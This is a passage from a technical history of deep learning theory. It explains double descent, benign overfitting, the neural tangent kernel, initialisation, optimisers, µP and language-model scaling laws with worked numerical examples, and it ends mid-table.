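Beyond the threshold, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest norm ‖w‖. Each added unit gives more solutions to choose from, so the smallest norm shrinks and the function becomes smoother. In an example with ten data points, the rescaled norm fell from 695 with 40 random units to 159 with 4,000.

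Networks with all layers trained also showed the peak. With 4,000 images of digits and ten outputs, it came at about 40,000 parameters, or only 50 hidden units, because the network had to match ten target values for each image. By the same count, a network needs about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet, so Belkin and colleagues thought the old U-shaped curve still applied to many ImageNet networks. This count is probably too high for classification, where the right label only needs the highest score. Zhang and colleagues had fitted most of ImageNet's labels, even random ones, with far fewer parameters.

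Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the peak in modern image and translation networks. They replaced the parameter count with a measure that includes the training method:

effective model complexity = the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε

They conjectured that raising this complexity helps when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may hurt when the two are about equal. Longer training raises the complexity, so the test error of a large network can fall, rise and fall again within one run. Adding data can move a network towards the peak in test error, and some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

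Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is imprecise, since they set ε to 0.1 by rule of thumb and could not define "well below". The effect was strongest when they had deliberately made some of the training labels wrong. With the original labels, the peak shrank to a plateau on CIFAR-10 but still appeared on CIFAR-100.

### Linear regression with 100 examples

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the same curve for linear regression. Each label is w·x plus noise of variance 1, and x has p independent features, also of variance 1. The method minimises the squared training error and, if several solutions reach zero, takes the one with the smallest norm. Let r² stand for the true ‖w‖². As n and p grow in a fixed ratio, the error on new inputs, beyond the unavoidable noise, approaches

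p/(n − p) if p < n

n/(p − n) + r²(1 − n/p) if p > n

The term r²(1 − n/p) is the squared bias, and the rest is variance. The table applies these limits to 100 examples.

| Features | Variance | Squared bias | Total if r² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 110 | 10 | 0.09r² | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.9r² | 4.6 |

At exactly 100 features, the limit is infinite. A hundred equations in a hundred unknowns have a single solution. That solution must reproduce the noise even in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, which requires very large weights. With 1,000 features, the method can spread the noise across many features, with only a little in each.

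To see how, suppose there is a single training example whose p features are each +1 or −1 and whose label contains noise of size 1. The smallest solution fits this noise by changing each weight by only 1/p. On a new input these changes mostly cancel, and their combined effect is about 1/√p. But the method also dilutes the true signal. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, it recovers on average a tenth of each true weight, which is why the bias is so large.

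This model therefore reproduces the peak and the second descent, but not the success of large networks. With r² = 5, the lowest error beyond the peak is about 3.5, at 181 features, while 50 features give an error of 1. (Each row assumes that the true rule uses exactly the available features.) Hastie and colleagues also studied a model in which every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities. Each new feature then adds information about those quantities, and the error keeps falling beyond the peak.

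Weight decay, which statisticians call ridge regression, can remove the peak. With r² = 1 and 100 features, the best penalty lowers the error from infinity to about 0.62. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) argues more generally that well-chosen penalties can remove the peak. In the model with hidden quantities, however, the best penalty shrinks to zero when features far outnumber examples, so fitting the data exactly works best.

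### When fitting the noise does no harm

A model overfits benignly if it fits noisy labels exactly and still comes close to the best possible error. Peter Bartlett and three colleagues found conditions for this in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the first k:

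r_k = (Σ λᵢ)/λ_(k+1) and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)²/Σ λᵢ², with sums over i > k

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and are smaller if a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The smallest-norm solution overfits benignly if, as n grows,

r₀/n → 0, k*/n → 0 and n/R_(k*) → 0

The total variance must be small enough, relative to the variance in the strongest direction, that the signal is not lost. There must be few strong directions compared with the number of examples, and the weak directions must far outnumber the examples so that the noise can spread across those directions.

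For example, a problem might have 1,000 training examples, ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. Then r₀ = 20, k* = 10 and R_(k*) = 100,000, so the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The solution fits the noise in each label using the part of that example that lies in the low-variance directions, which is almost perpendicular to the corresponding part of any new input. The noise adds an error of about 2% of its own variance, and the signal shrinks by about 1%. Nagarajan and Kolter's example, in which uniform convergence failed, had a similar structure. The features in the previous table fail the first condition because they are all equally strong, which makes r₀ equal to p.

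*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that these conditions depend on the norm the method minimises and the shape of the data's distribution, as well as on the number of parameters. Whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

### Implicit bias

All these results assume a method that picks the smallest solution. In linear regression, gradient descent does this without any penalty. If the weights start at zero, every step adds a combination of training inputs, and the smallest exact solution is the only exact solution of this form.

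For classification, Daniel Soudry and four colleagues proved a similar result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018). Suppose a linear rule can get every training example right, and training minimises the logistic loss or the similar

Σ e^(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)

This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after the last training mistake has gone. Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to e^(−yᵢ w·xᵢ). If w has length 10, an example at distance 1 from the boundary pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one at distance 2. The nearest examples therefore determine the direction in which w grows, and Soudry and colleagues showed that

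w(t) ≈ ŵ ln t

after t steps, where ŵ is the solution of a support vector machine. Gradient descent thus finds the boundary with the largest margin, although nobody has asked for a margin. It gets there very slowly, since the remaining difference in direction shrinks like 1/ln t, and going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. This gives one reason why the test error can keep improving after the training error has reached zero, as it did in boosting.

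The theorem covers linear rules, and Hastie and colleagues describe the bias of gradient descent in fully nonlinear models as a broadly open problem. Chatterjee and Zielinski doubt that the final solution can ultimately explain generalisation, because stopping training early usually gives an even smaller generalisation gap. To strengthen gradient descent's preference for features that many examples share, they propose replacing the average gradient with a more robust summary such as the median. In their illustration with four training examples, the median gradient is zero for each feature private to one example, so training would use only the shared feature.

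### The neural tangent kernel

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler connected neural networks to these linear results, in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Close to its random starting parameters θ₀, a network f is approximately linear in its parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The slopes ∇f(x; θ₀) serve as a fixed list of features, one for each parameter. Their dot product for two inputs,

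K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

is a kernel of the kind that support vector machines use. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a function that does not depend on the random start and stays constant during training. Very roughly, if a million weights each affect the output with a slope of 0.001, changing the output by 1 takes a move of only 0.001 in each, too little to alter the features.

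Under squared loss, the errors e on the training examples then shrink according to

de/dt = −Ke

where K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples. An error pattern that belongs to an eigenvalue κ of this table decays like e^(−κt). If every eigenvalue is positive, gradient descent reaches zero training loss even though the loss is not convex. This answered, for very wide networks, the old fear of poor local minima. Apart from its random starting output, the trained network also equals the smallest-norm solution for the kernel, so the theory of double descent and benign overfitting applies to it.

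Theorists used this to predict learning curves. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* predicts them for kernel regression and infinitely wide networks, but the predictions require the eigenvalues of the kernel on the full dataset. In one solvable case, the peak in the learning curve came entirely from fitting noisy labels.

This theory assumes that features stay fixed during training, so it does not describe networks that learn new ones. Fixed features can greatly increase the number of training examples needed. Suppose the label is the parity of three unknown bits out of 100. There are 161,700 such parities, all uncorrelated. A kernel solution is a weighted sum of n functions K(·, xᵢ), one for each training example, which can capture on average at most n/161,700 of a parity's variance. Even 80,000 examples would leave about half of it unexplained.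 By the finite-class formula for perfect fits, 300 examples contain enough information for 95% accuracy, and a network that can change its first layer may learn to pick out the three bits.

The difference was smaller on photographs. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about six percentage points below the corresponding finite network. Researchers have since studied other infinite-width limits in which the features do change, and engineers later used these to help tune large networks.

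### What physicists had calculated by 1990

Belkin and colleagues discussed why double descent had been historically absent. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that it had appeared in earlier work. F. Vallet and colleagues saw the peak in experiments with artificial data in 1989, and Manfred Opper and colleagues derived it mathematically in 1990. In 1998 Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin improved a classifier at the peak by adding random, meaningless features, and in 2000 Duin plotted similar curves for real data.

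Physicists calculated how a learning machine behaves on average, whereas Vapnik and Valiant had studied the worst case. The physicists treated the machine like a gas, whose temperature and pressure can be predicted even though the motion of each molecule cannot. They assumed random inputs and a true rule of a known kind, let the number of examples and the number of weights grow in a fixed ratio, and computed the typical error.

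In one standard problem, a hidden linear rule labels random inputs +1 or −1, and a learner fits the labels by smallest-norm regression. With 100 weights, the large-system formulas give an error of 34% after 50 examples, 50% after 100 and 21% after 200. At 100 examples the learner does no better than chance, even though every label is correct. The labels jump from −1 to +1 where a linear function would change gradually, and this mismatch acts as noise in the regression.

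Belkin and colleagues give several reasons why people might overlook such a peak. Classical statisticians worked with small, fixed sets of features, or used regularisation, which flattens the peak. In neural networks the peak is narrow, early stopping hides it, and results for small networks vary with the random starting weights. People building networks probably also missed the early calculations because these appeared in physics journals, where they would not look for advice on a network's size, and usually showed error against the number of examples for each weight. Loog and colleagues also note that linear support vector machines, which many researchers adopted in the 1990s, showed no peak in these studies.

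This history weakens the claim that the theory written before deep learning was a failure. Worst-case theory gave no useful bounds for large networks, but two decades before AlexNet, average-case theory had correctly predicted that a model can improve as it grows past the point of fitting its data exactly. Little evidence suggests that this prediction guided anyone who built large networks. The physicists had derived it for linear models with random inputs, where a small model often still beats a very large one. Reading their papers in 1993 would have given a builder reason to doubt capacity control, but not to expect that a network with 60 million parameters would beat other methods at recognising photographs.

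### Objections and open questions

Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that, for methods other than deep networks, double descent is partly an effect of how people draw the graph. Belkin and colleagues, in their experiments with decision trees, first let a tree grow until it fitted the data, then averaged more and more such trees. They plotted both changes on one axis as growing complexity. Curth and colleagues found that the second descent starts where the experimenter switches from one kind of growth to the other, and that each kind alone gives a traditional curve.

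They also proposed a different way to count parameters. A linear regression predicts each new label as a weighted sum of the training labels, and their count is n times the average sum of the squared weights. The counts for the four rows of the regression table are 100, 900, 1,000 and 11. An ordinary regression with ten features also has a count of 11, so by this measure the model with 1,000 features is simple and the second descent disappears. But in this example the count is just the variance multiplied by 100, so it doesn't explain why the variance falls. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applied a similar count to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found that it also fell on test data as the networks grew past the threshold.

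Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, question the practical importance of double descent. They point out that it generally does not appear in measurements of how language models improve with size, and that it is not expected with appropriate regularisation. They still credit it with prompting researchers to reconsider memorisation and the bias-variance trade-off. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) goes further and argues that older tools can explain double descent.

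By 2026, theorists could explain how an oversized model generalises if it is linear, or if it is a very wide network that keeps its initial features. They had no comparable explanation for networks that learn their features from photographs or text. Simon and colleagues, including Jacot, expect the missing theory to resemble physics and propose calling it "learning mechanics".

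## 2010–2026: Theory that changed how networks are trained

Some mathematics changed how engineers train networks, but little of it concerned generalisation. Most of it dealt with the more modest problem of keeping the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking out of control. A theory deserves credit for a practice if the calculation came first and engineers adopted the practice because of it, but few cases clearly meet both conditions.

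### Random starting weights

The builder has to choose the typical size of the random starting weights. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, wanted to know why gradient descent from a random start did so poorly in deep networks. They followed the variance of the signal from layer to layer. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs with an average square of q, using independent random weights of variance v. Its sum then has variance nvq. If the units respond almost linearly to small inputs, the variance after L layers is

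q · (nv)^L

A common rule at the time set v, the variance of a layer's initial weights, to 1/(3n), where n is the number of the layer's inputs. Each layer then cuts the variance of the signal to a third, so after ten layers the typical signal is 243 times smaller. The signal stays the same size only if nv = 1. The slopes that backpropagation calculates follow the same formula, with m, the number of the layer's outputs, in place of n. Since n and m often differ, Glorot and Bengio compromised on v = 2/(n + m), and reported substantially faster training. In one of their comparisons, on artificial pictures of shapes, a five-layer network with the new weights had a test error of 50.47%, against 59.47% for a support vector machine (quoted in Fleuret's course slides, *Parameter initialization*).

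He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, repeated the calculation for ReLUs. A ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which halves the average square, so the starting weights should have a variance of 2/n. With 1/n, the signal's variance after 30 layers would fall to about a billionth of its original value. In their experiments, a 30-layer network stalled with Glorot and Bengio's formula and trained with the new one, though it was less accurate than a 14-layer network. Their best system had an error of 4.94% on the ImageNet contest task, below the 5.1% measured for a person. That system also used a new kind of unit, so the starting weights don't fully explain the result.

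Initialisation comes close to meeting both conditions. LeCun and colleagues had recommended v = 1/n in 1998 on similar grounds, and the 2015 formula gave builders of ReLU networks a new value that they would otherwise have found by trial. But PyTorch, a widely used software library, has long given fully connected layers a default variance of 1/(3n), the rule that Glorot and Bengio criticised. This default often works anyway because later networks rescale signals as they pass through the layers.

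### Batch normalisation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the best-known method of rescaling in 2015. For each unit, batch normalisation takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its input sum z over the current batch of training examples, and replaces z with

γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where training also adjusts γ and β. An image network reached the same accuracy as before in 14 times fewer steps. Ioffe and Szegedy gave a reason that borrowed from the study of changing data sources. As the early layers learn, the inputs to later layers change their distribution, a problem they called internal covariate shift, and normalising was supposed to reduce it. Rahimi used this explanation in his 2017 alchemy speech as an example of what was wrong with the field.

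In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They added random noise after each normalisation, with a mean and variance that changed at every step, which made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained about as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than one with none. They also found that batch normalisation didn't reliably reduce how much a layer's gradient changed when the layers before it were updated. They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the slope at one point remains a good guide for a longer step.

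Here an idea came before the practice and guided the method's design. But engineers adopted the method because networks trained faster with it, and they kept it after the idea failed as an explanation. Anyone counting theory's successes has to decide whether to include a wrong explanation that inspired a good method.

### Optimisers

Adam, the standard method for training language models, also came partly from theory. In 2011 John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer derived AdaGrad from worst-case bounds for convex problems. It divides each parameter's step by the root of the sum of all its past squared gradients, so rarely used parameters take larger steps. Hinton suggested in a lecture replacing the sum with a moving average, and Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba added momentum in 2014 to make Adam. In Adam, each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, whether its gradients are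 large or small.

Kingma and Ba also published a proof that Adam converges on convex problems. In 2018, Sashank Reddi and colleagues found an error in it and gave a simple counterexample in which every third gradient is large and points the right way, while the two in between are small and point the wrong way. Adam shrinks the large gradient so much that the two small ones outweigh it. Engineers kept using Adam because their networks did not seem to behave like the counterexample.

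Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It writes the proposed update as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the update's independent directions, and applies UVᵀ instead, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become 1. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss faster than any other update that can change the layer's output by no more than the same amount. But Jordan and colleagues developed Muon in a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and large models needed further adjustments. According to *MuonAll* (2025), researchers added weight decay and rescaled the updates before they used Muon to train Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, which here means that it uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token.

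Worst-case analysis again predicts training speed poorly. In practice Muon only approximates UVᵀ, and allowing for the approximation error introduces large factors into the convergence bounds. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) found in experiments on language models with 124 million to 600 million parameters that these factors need not slow training. Simon and colleagues cite Muon among the optimisers that theory motivated, but also write that nobody fundamentally understands why Adam and Muon beat plain stochastic gradient descent on language models.

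### Sharpness

Sharpness-aware minimisation came directly from a generalisation bound. In 2020 Pierre Foret and colleagues started from a theorem of the form

true loss ≤ (maximum of the training loss at θ + r, over all r of length at most ρ) + a capacity term

The first term is low only if the loss stays low all around θ, in other words if the minimum is flat. The capacity term grows with the number of parameters, which makes the bound vacuous for large networks. Foret and colleagues replaced that term with ordinary weight decay and minimised the rest. Each step moves the parameters a distance ρ uphill, measures the slope there, and applies it at the original position:

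θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖)

This needs two gradient calculations instead of one, but it lowered the ImageNet error of a 152-layer network by roughly two percentage points. Although the bound predicted nothing, it came first and led to this better training method.

It is less certain that the method works for the reason given. A ReLU network computes the same function if we multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10, but its sharpness changes, so sharpness as Foret and colleagues measured it can't by itself determine the test error. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion reported in 2022 that the method helps when it seeks the worst r for each small batch, but does little when it uses one r for the whole training set, even though the bound concerns the whole set. In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues studied modern image and language networks using measures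 of sharpness that such rescaling does not affect. They found that sharpness correlated better with settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation, and that in several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a new source.

Theory partly explains the link between sharpness and the learning rate. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so training diverges if h exceeds 2/η (200 when η = 0.01). Simon and colleagues report that in real networks the largest curvature typically rises during training until it reaches 2/η, then stays near it because the growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions. A larger learning rate therefore already favours flatter minima. They list why this sometimes improves generalisation as an open problem.

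### Learning rates for wide networks

Developers can try twenty learning rates on a small language model but not on one that takes months to train, and the best rate for the small model is usually wrong for the large one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu approached this problem in 2021 through the theory of infinitely wide networks. They showed that any way of scaling the training settings with width that keeps training stable and allows the network to learn either leaves its features fixed, as in the neural tangent kernel, or lets them change. The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, lets every layer's features change as much as possible without making training unstable.

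*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a network that computes (v·u)x, where u and v each hold n weights. In the standard setup, the weights in u start with variance 1 and those in v with variance 1/n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes u to u + θv and v to v + θu, where θ depends on the training example. The output now contains the term θ(u·u), which is about θn. If θ is 0.1, that term is about 10 in a network with 100 hidden units and about 1,000 in one with 10,000.

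Dividing the learning rate by n for both u and v would stop this, but u would then hardly change. µP initializes the entries of v with variance 1/n² and uses a learning rate of 1/n for v and n for u. The two main changes to the output, θ(u·u)/n and θn(v·v), are both about θ at any width.

With Adam, the learning rates differ because each weight moves by about η regardless of the size of its gradient. A hidden unit adds up n inputs, and if the n weight changes line up with them, the sum changes by about ηn, so the unit's learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/n. An embedding, the list of numbers that a language model looks up for each token, doesn't involve such a sum, so its rate stays the same. Widening the network from 256 to 4,096 units per layer therefore divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 16 but leaves the embeddings' rate unchanged. The builder tunes the small model,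 then uses these rules to adapt its settings for the large one.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters this way and used its settings to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning used 7% as much computation as the training run. The new model beat the published 6.7-billion model on most tests and roughly matched one twice its size. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the new model also used a different form of attention and more precise arithmetic. In a smaller but fairer test on translation, with equal computation, copying settings from a model a quarter as wide gave a median score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. Copying settings without µP made training diverge.

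In this case the calculation clearly came before the practice, which then spread. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists five language-model projects whose published recipes used variants of µP. Meta's Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, configuration files suggest that xAI's Grok-2 used µP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the 2022 paper, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI. The evidence for these commercial models is circumstantial, since their makers have not published the details.

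### µP at real widths

The theory lets the width grow while the number of training steps stays fixed, but real runs have far more steps than units per layer. It also assumes a fixed dataset and weight changes that line up fully with a layer's inputs. Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment while training language models and found that the assumptions held only briefly at the start. After that, wide and narrow networks needed weight changes of about the same relative size. Weight decay provides these if the builder adjusts it correctly. Under AdamW, the usual combination of Adam and weight decay, each step eventually changes the weights by a fraction proportional to

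√(ηλ)

where λ is the strength of the decay. When µP divides η by 16, this fraction falls to a quarter. If the builder also multiplies λ by 16, it stays the same, and learning rates then transfer well between widths. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP works mainly as a warmup, a period of smaller steps at the beginning, and that a stronger explicit warmup can largely replace it.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, looked for the part of µP that matters. For language models trained with AdamW, they identified four differences from a standard setup whose learning rates all fall like 1/n:

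| Setting | Standard | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of embeddings | 1/n | constant |
| Starting variance of output weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate of normalisation layers | 1/n | constant |
| Attention scores divided by (for vectors of length d) | √d | d |

They trained networks with all 16 combinations. Changing only the embeddings' learning rate made the standard setup transfer about as well as µP. This was consistent with part of the theory's reasoning, since the 2022 paper had already warned that a lower overall rate would leave embeddings almost untrained.

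Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, got a result that is hard to reconcile with this one. They found no significant gain from giving embeddings, or any other part of the network, a learning rate of its own. They also compared µP with a formula fitted to experiments on smaller models, in which the best rate is proportional to

N^(−0.2219) · D^(−0.3509)

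for model size N and D training tokens. Doubling the data thus lowers the best rate by 22%. On mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens, the fitted formula gave clearly better results than µP. Part of the conflict may come from the starting weights. Zhou and colleagues began with small embeddings, which the same learning rate changes faster in proportion to their size.

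*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that under µP, the best peak learning rate transfers across widths but not across training lengths, because longer runs work best with smaller rates. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found imperfect transfer across widths in its experiments with Muon.

Even where transfer works, the theory only partly explains it. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives what it calls the first proof, three years after engineers began using the method, and the proof covers only networks without nonlinear units. Yang and colleagues had earlier pointed out that the method needs the best learning rate to settle at a much smaller width than the loss, but they could not explain why it does. The small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, yet the large model is worth training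 only if its loss is still much lower.

### Learning mechanics

µP is one of the main exhibits in the 2026 case for a theory of deep learning. Having conceded that theory plays little role in daily practice, Simon and colleagues list exceptions: scaling laws, rules for adjusting settings with size, optimisers such as Muon, and methods based on the neural tangent kernel for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. They call these "local theories", each useful for one part of the system without explaining the whole. The list mixes different kinds of guidance. µP began as a calculation, whereas scaling laws began as curves fitted to measurements. Another rule they discuss, that doubling the batch size calls for doubling the learning rate in stochastic gradient descent, was a rule of thumb that theorists later clarified. For adaptive methods such as Adam, theorists instead derived a square-root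 rule, so a batch four times as large calls for a rate twice as high.

Learning mechanics favours average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. Much of it rests on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the assumption that real networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones, much as a weather model approximates the atmosphere on a grid. They say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that builders could get in no other way. They also want theorists to state where the theory breaks down.

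Simon and colleagues answer the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory by arguing that theorists have only recently had successful large networks to measure, and that established sciences also took decades. They expect progress within ten years on questions such as why some optimisers work better and whether builders can do without hand-tuned settings. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, lists even fewer frameworks that predict well beyond the cases they came from, naming only infinite-width theory and scaling laws. Nguyen notes that practitioners still choose many settings by extensive search and expert intuition, and that in deep learning careful testing substitutes for prior understanding.

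## 1993–2026: Scaling laws as the working predictor of performance

Scaling laws are the other framework on Nguyen's short list. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the measured losses of small training runs and then use to predict the losses of larger ones. The idea predates large language models by decades.

### Three weeks of training

In 1993 a group at Bell Labs that included Vapnik and Jackel had to decide whether a new digit network deserved a full training run on 60,000 pictures, which would take three weeks. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, warn that testing every design on a small sample can favour the wrong one, because the best design for 10,000 pictures may fall behind once there are more than 15,000. They proposed to measure each design at several sample sizes and extrapolate. As the number of examples n grows, the test error falls and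 the training error rises towards the same limit a:

test error = a + b/n^α

training error = a − b/n^α

The training and test errors add up to 2a and differ by 2b/n^α, so both the sum and the difference follow straight lines when plotted against n on logarithmic scales. Suppose a network has a training error of 6% and a test error of 14% after 2,500 examples, and a training error of 8% and a test error of 12% after 10,000. The sum is 20% both times, so a is 10%. Quadrupling the data halved the difference, so α is ½. With 40,000 examples, the test error should be 11%.

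The new network was a version of LeNet with more feature maps. From three measurements on smaller training sets, Cortes and colleagues predicted that its test error after training on all 60,000 pictures would be less than half of LeNet's. They then trained it on the full set, and the measured error was close to the prediction.

Although Vapnik was one of Cortes's co-authors, their method uses no VC bound. Its theoretical support came from physicists' average-case calculations for networks with many weights, which gave exponents between ½ and 1. Cortes and colleagues also noticed that the exponent was smaller on harder tasks, and they knew of no theory that explained this.

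### Power laws in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using roughly 50 years of graphics-processor time. They took large datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, cut each into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model size for every subset. Once a subset was large enough for a model to beat guessing, the error followed a power law, c/n^β. The table compares their exponents with the classical rates.

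| | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical rate 1/n | 1 | 2 times |
| Classical rate 1/√n | 0.5 | 4 times |
| ImageNet, wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech, wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word, average loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The last figure only illustrates how flat the curve is, since the loss would probably reach its lower limit first. Anyone who used the classical rates to estimate how much data they needed would have arrived at a figure that was far too low.

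Better designs lowered the curves but did not make them steeper. Two quite different networks for predicting words had the same exponent to within about 1%. If this holds generally, a builder can compare designs on small datasets and expect any gain to carry over to large ones. But Hestness and colleagues treated a point above the line as a sign of poor tuning, and adjusted the batch size and learning rate until most of the gap closed. Their laws therefore describe well-tuned models, and their expectation of a straight line influenced how long they kept tuning.

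### Loss as a function of model size

Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Writing N for the number of parameters (without embeddings) and D for the number of training tokens, they found

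loss = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076 if only the model's size limits it

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095 if only the data limit it

Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by 5%. The network's shape hardly mattered, and a model with 6 wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows like C^0.73 with the compute C, while the amount of data grows only like C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. They summed this up as "Big models may be more important than big data." According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the recommendation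 led to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and the same amount of text.

Kaplan and colleagues saw that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. Under their recommended split, the data grow so slowly that the data law eventually limits the loss to falling as C^(−0.03), while under the compute law it falls as C^(−0.05). They estimated that the two laws would conflict at about 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Within two years, Gopher had been trained with 5.8 × 10²³ operations, close to that estimate.

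### The correction of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
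2. They fixed nine compute budgets, tried many model sizes within each, and found the size with the lowest loss.
3. They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

The three methods found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so model size and data should grow about equally. Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement with the earlier law to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. The OpenAI group had used one schedule for all runs and measured losses partway through, when the rate was still high, so those losses were higher than a shorter schedule would have produced. Most of the earlier models were also much smaller, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

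Their formula is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can foresee every word. The other terms are the cost of a limited model and of limited training data. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. The formula gives

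1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99 for Gopher. Gopher's extra parameters lower the loss by 0.03 compared with Chinchilla, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09. As predicted, Chinchilla had lower losses than Gopher on all 19 collections of text in one benchmark. It also answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Part of the gain came from Chinchilla's better optimiser and more precise arithmetic.

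The constants in the formula turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. They got

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

A lead author confirmed that the original fit had stopped too early because of how the fitting program scaled its objective. Rounding also made the published exponents less accurate. One warning sign was a confidence interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The table shows the effect on the two models.

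| | Floor E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
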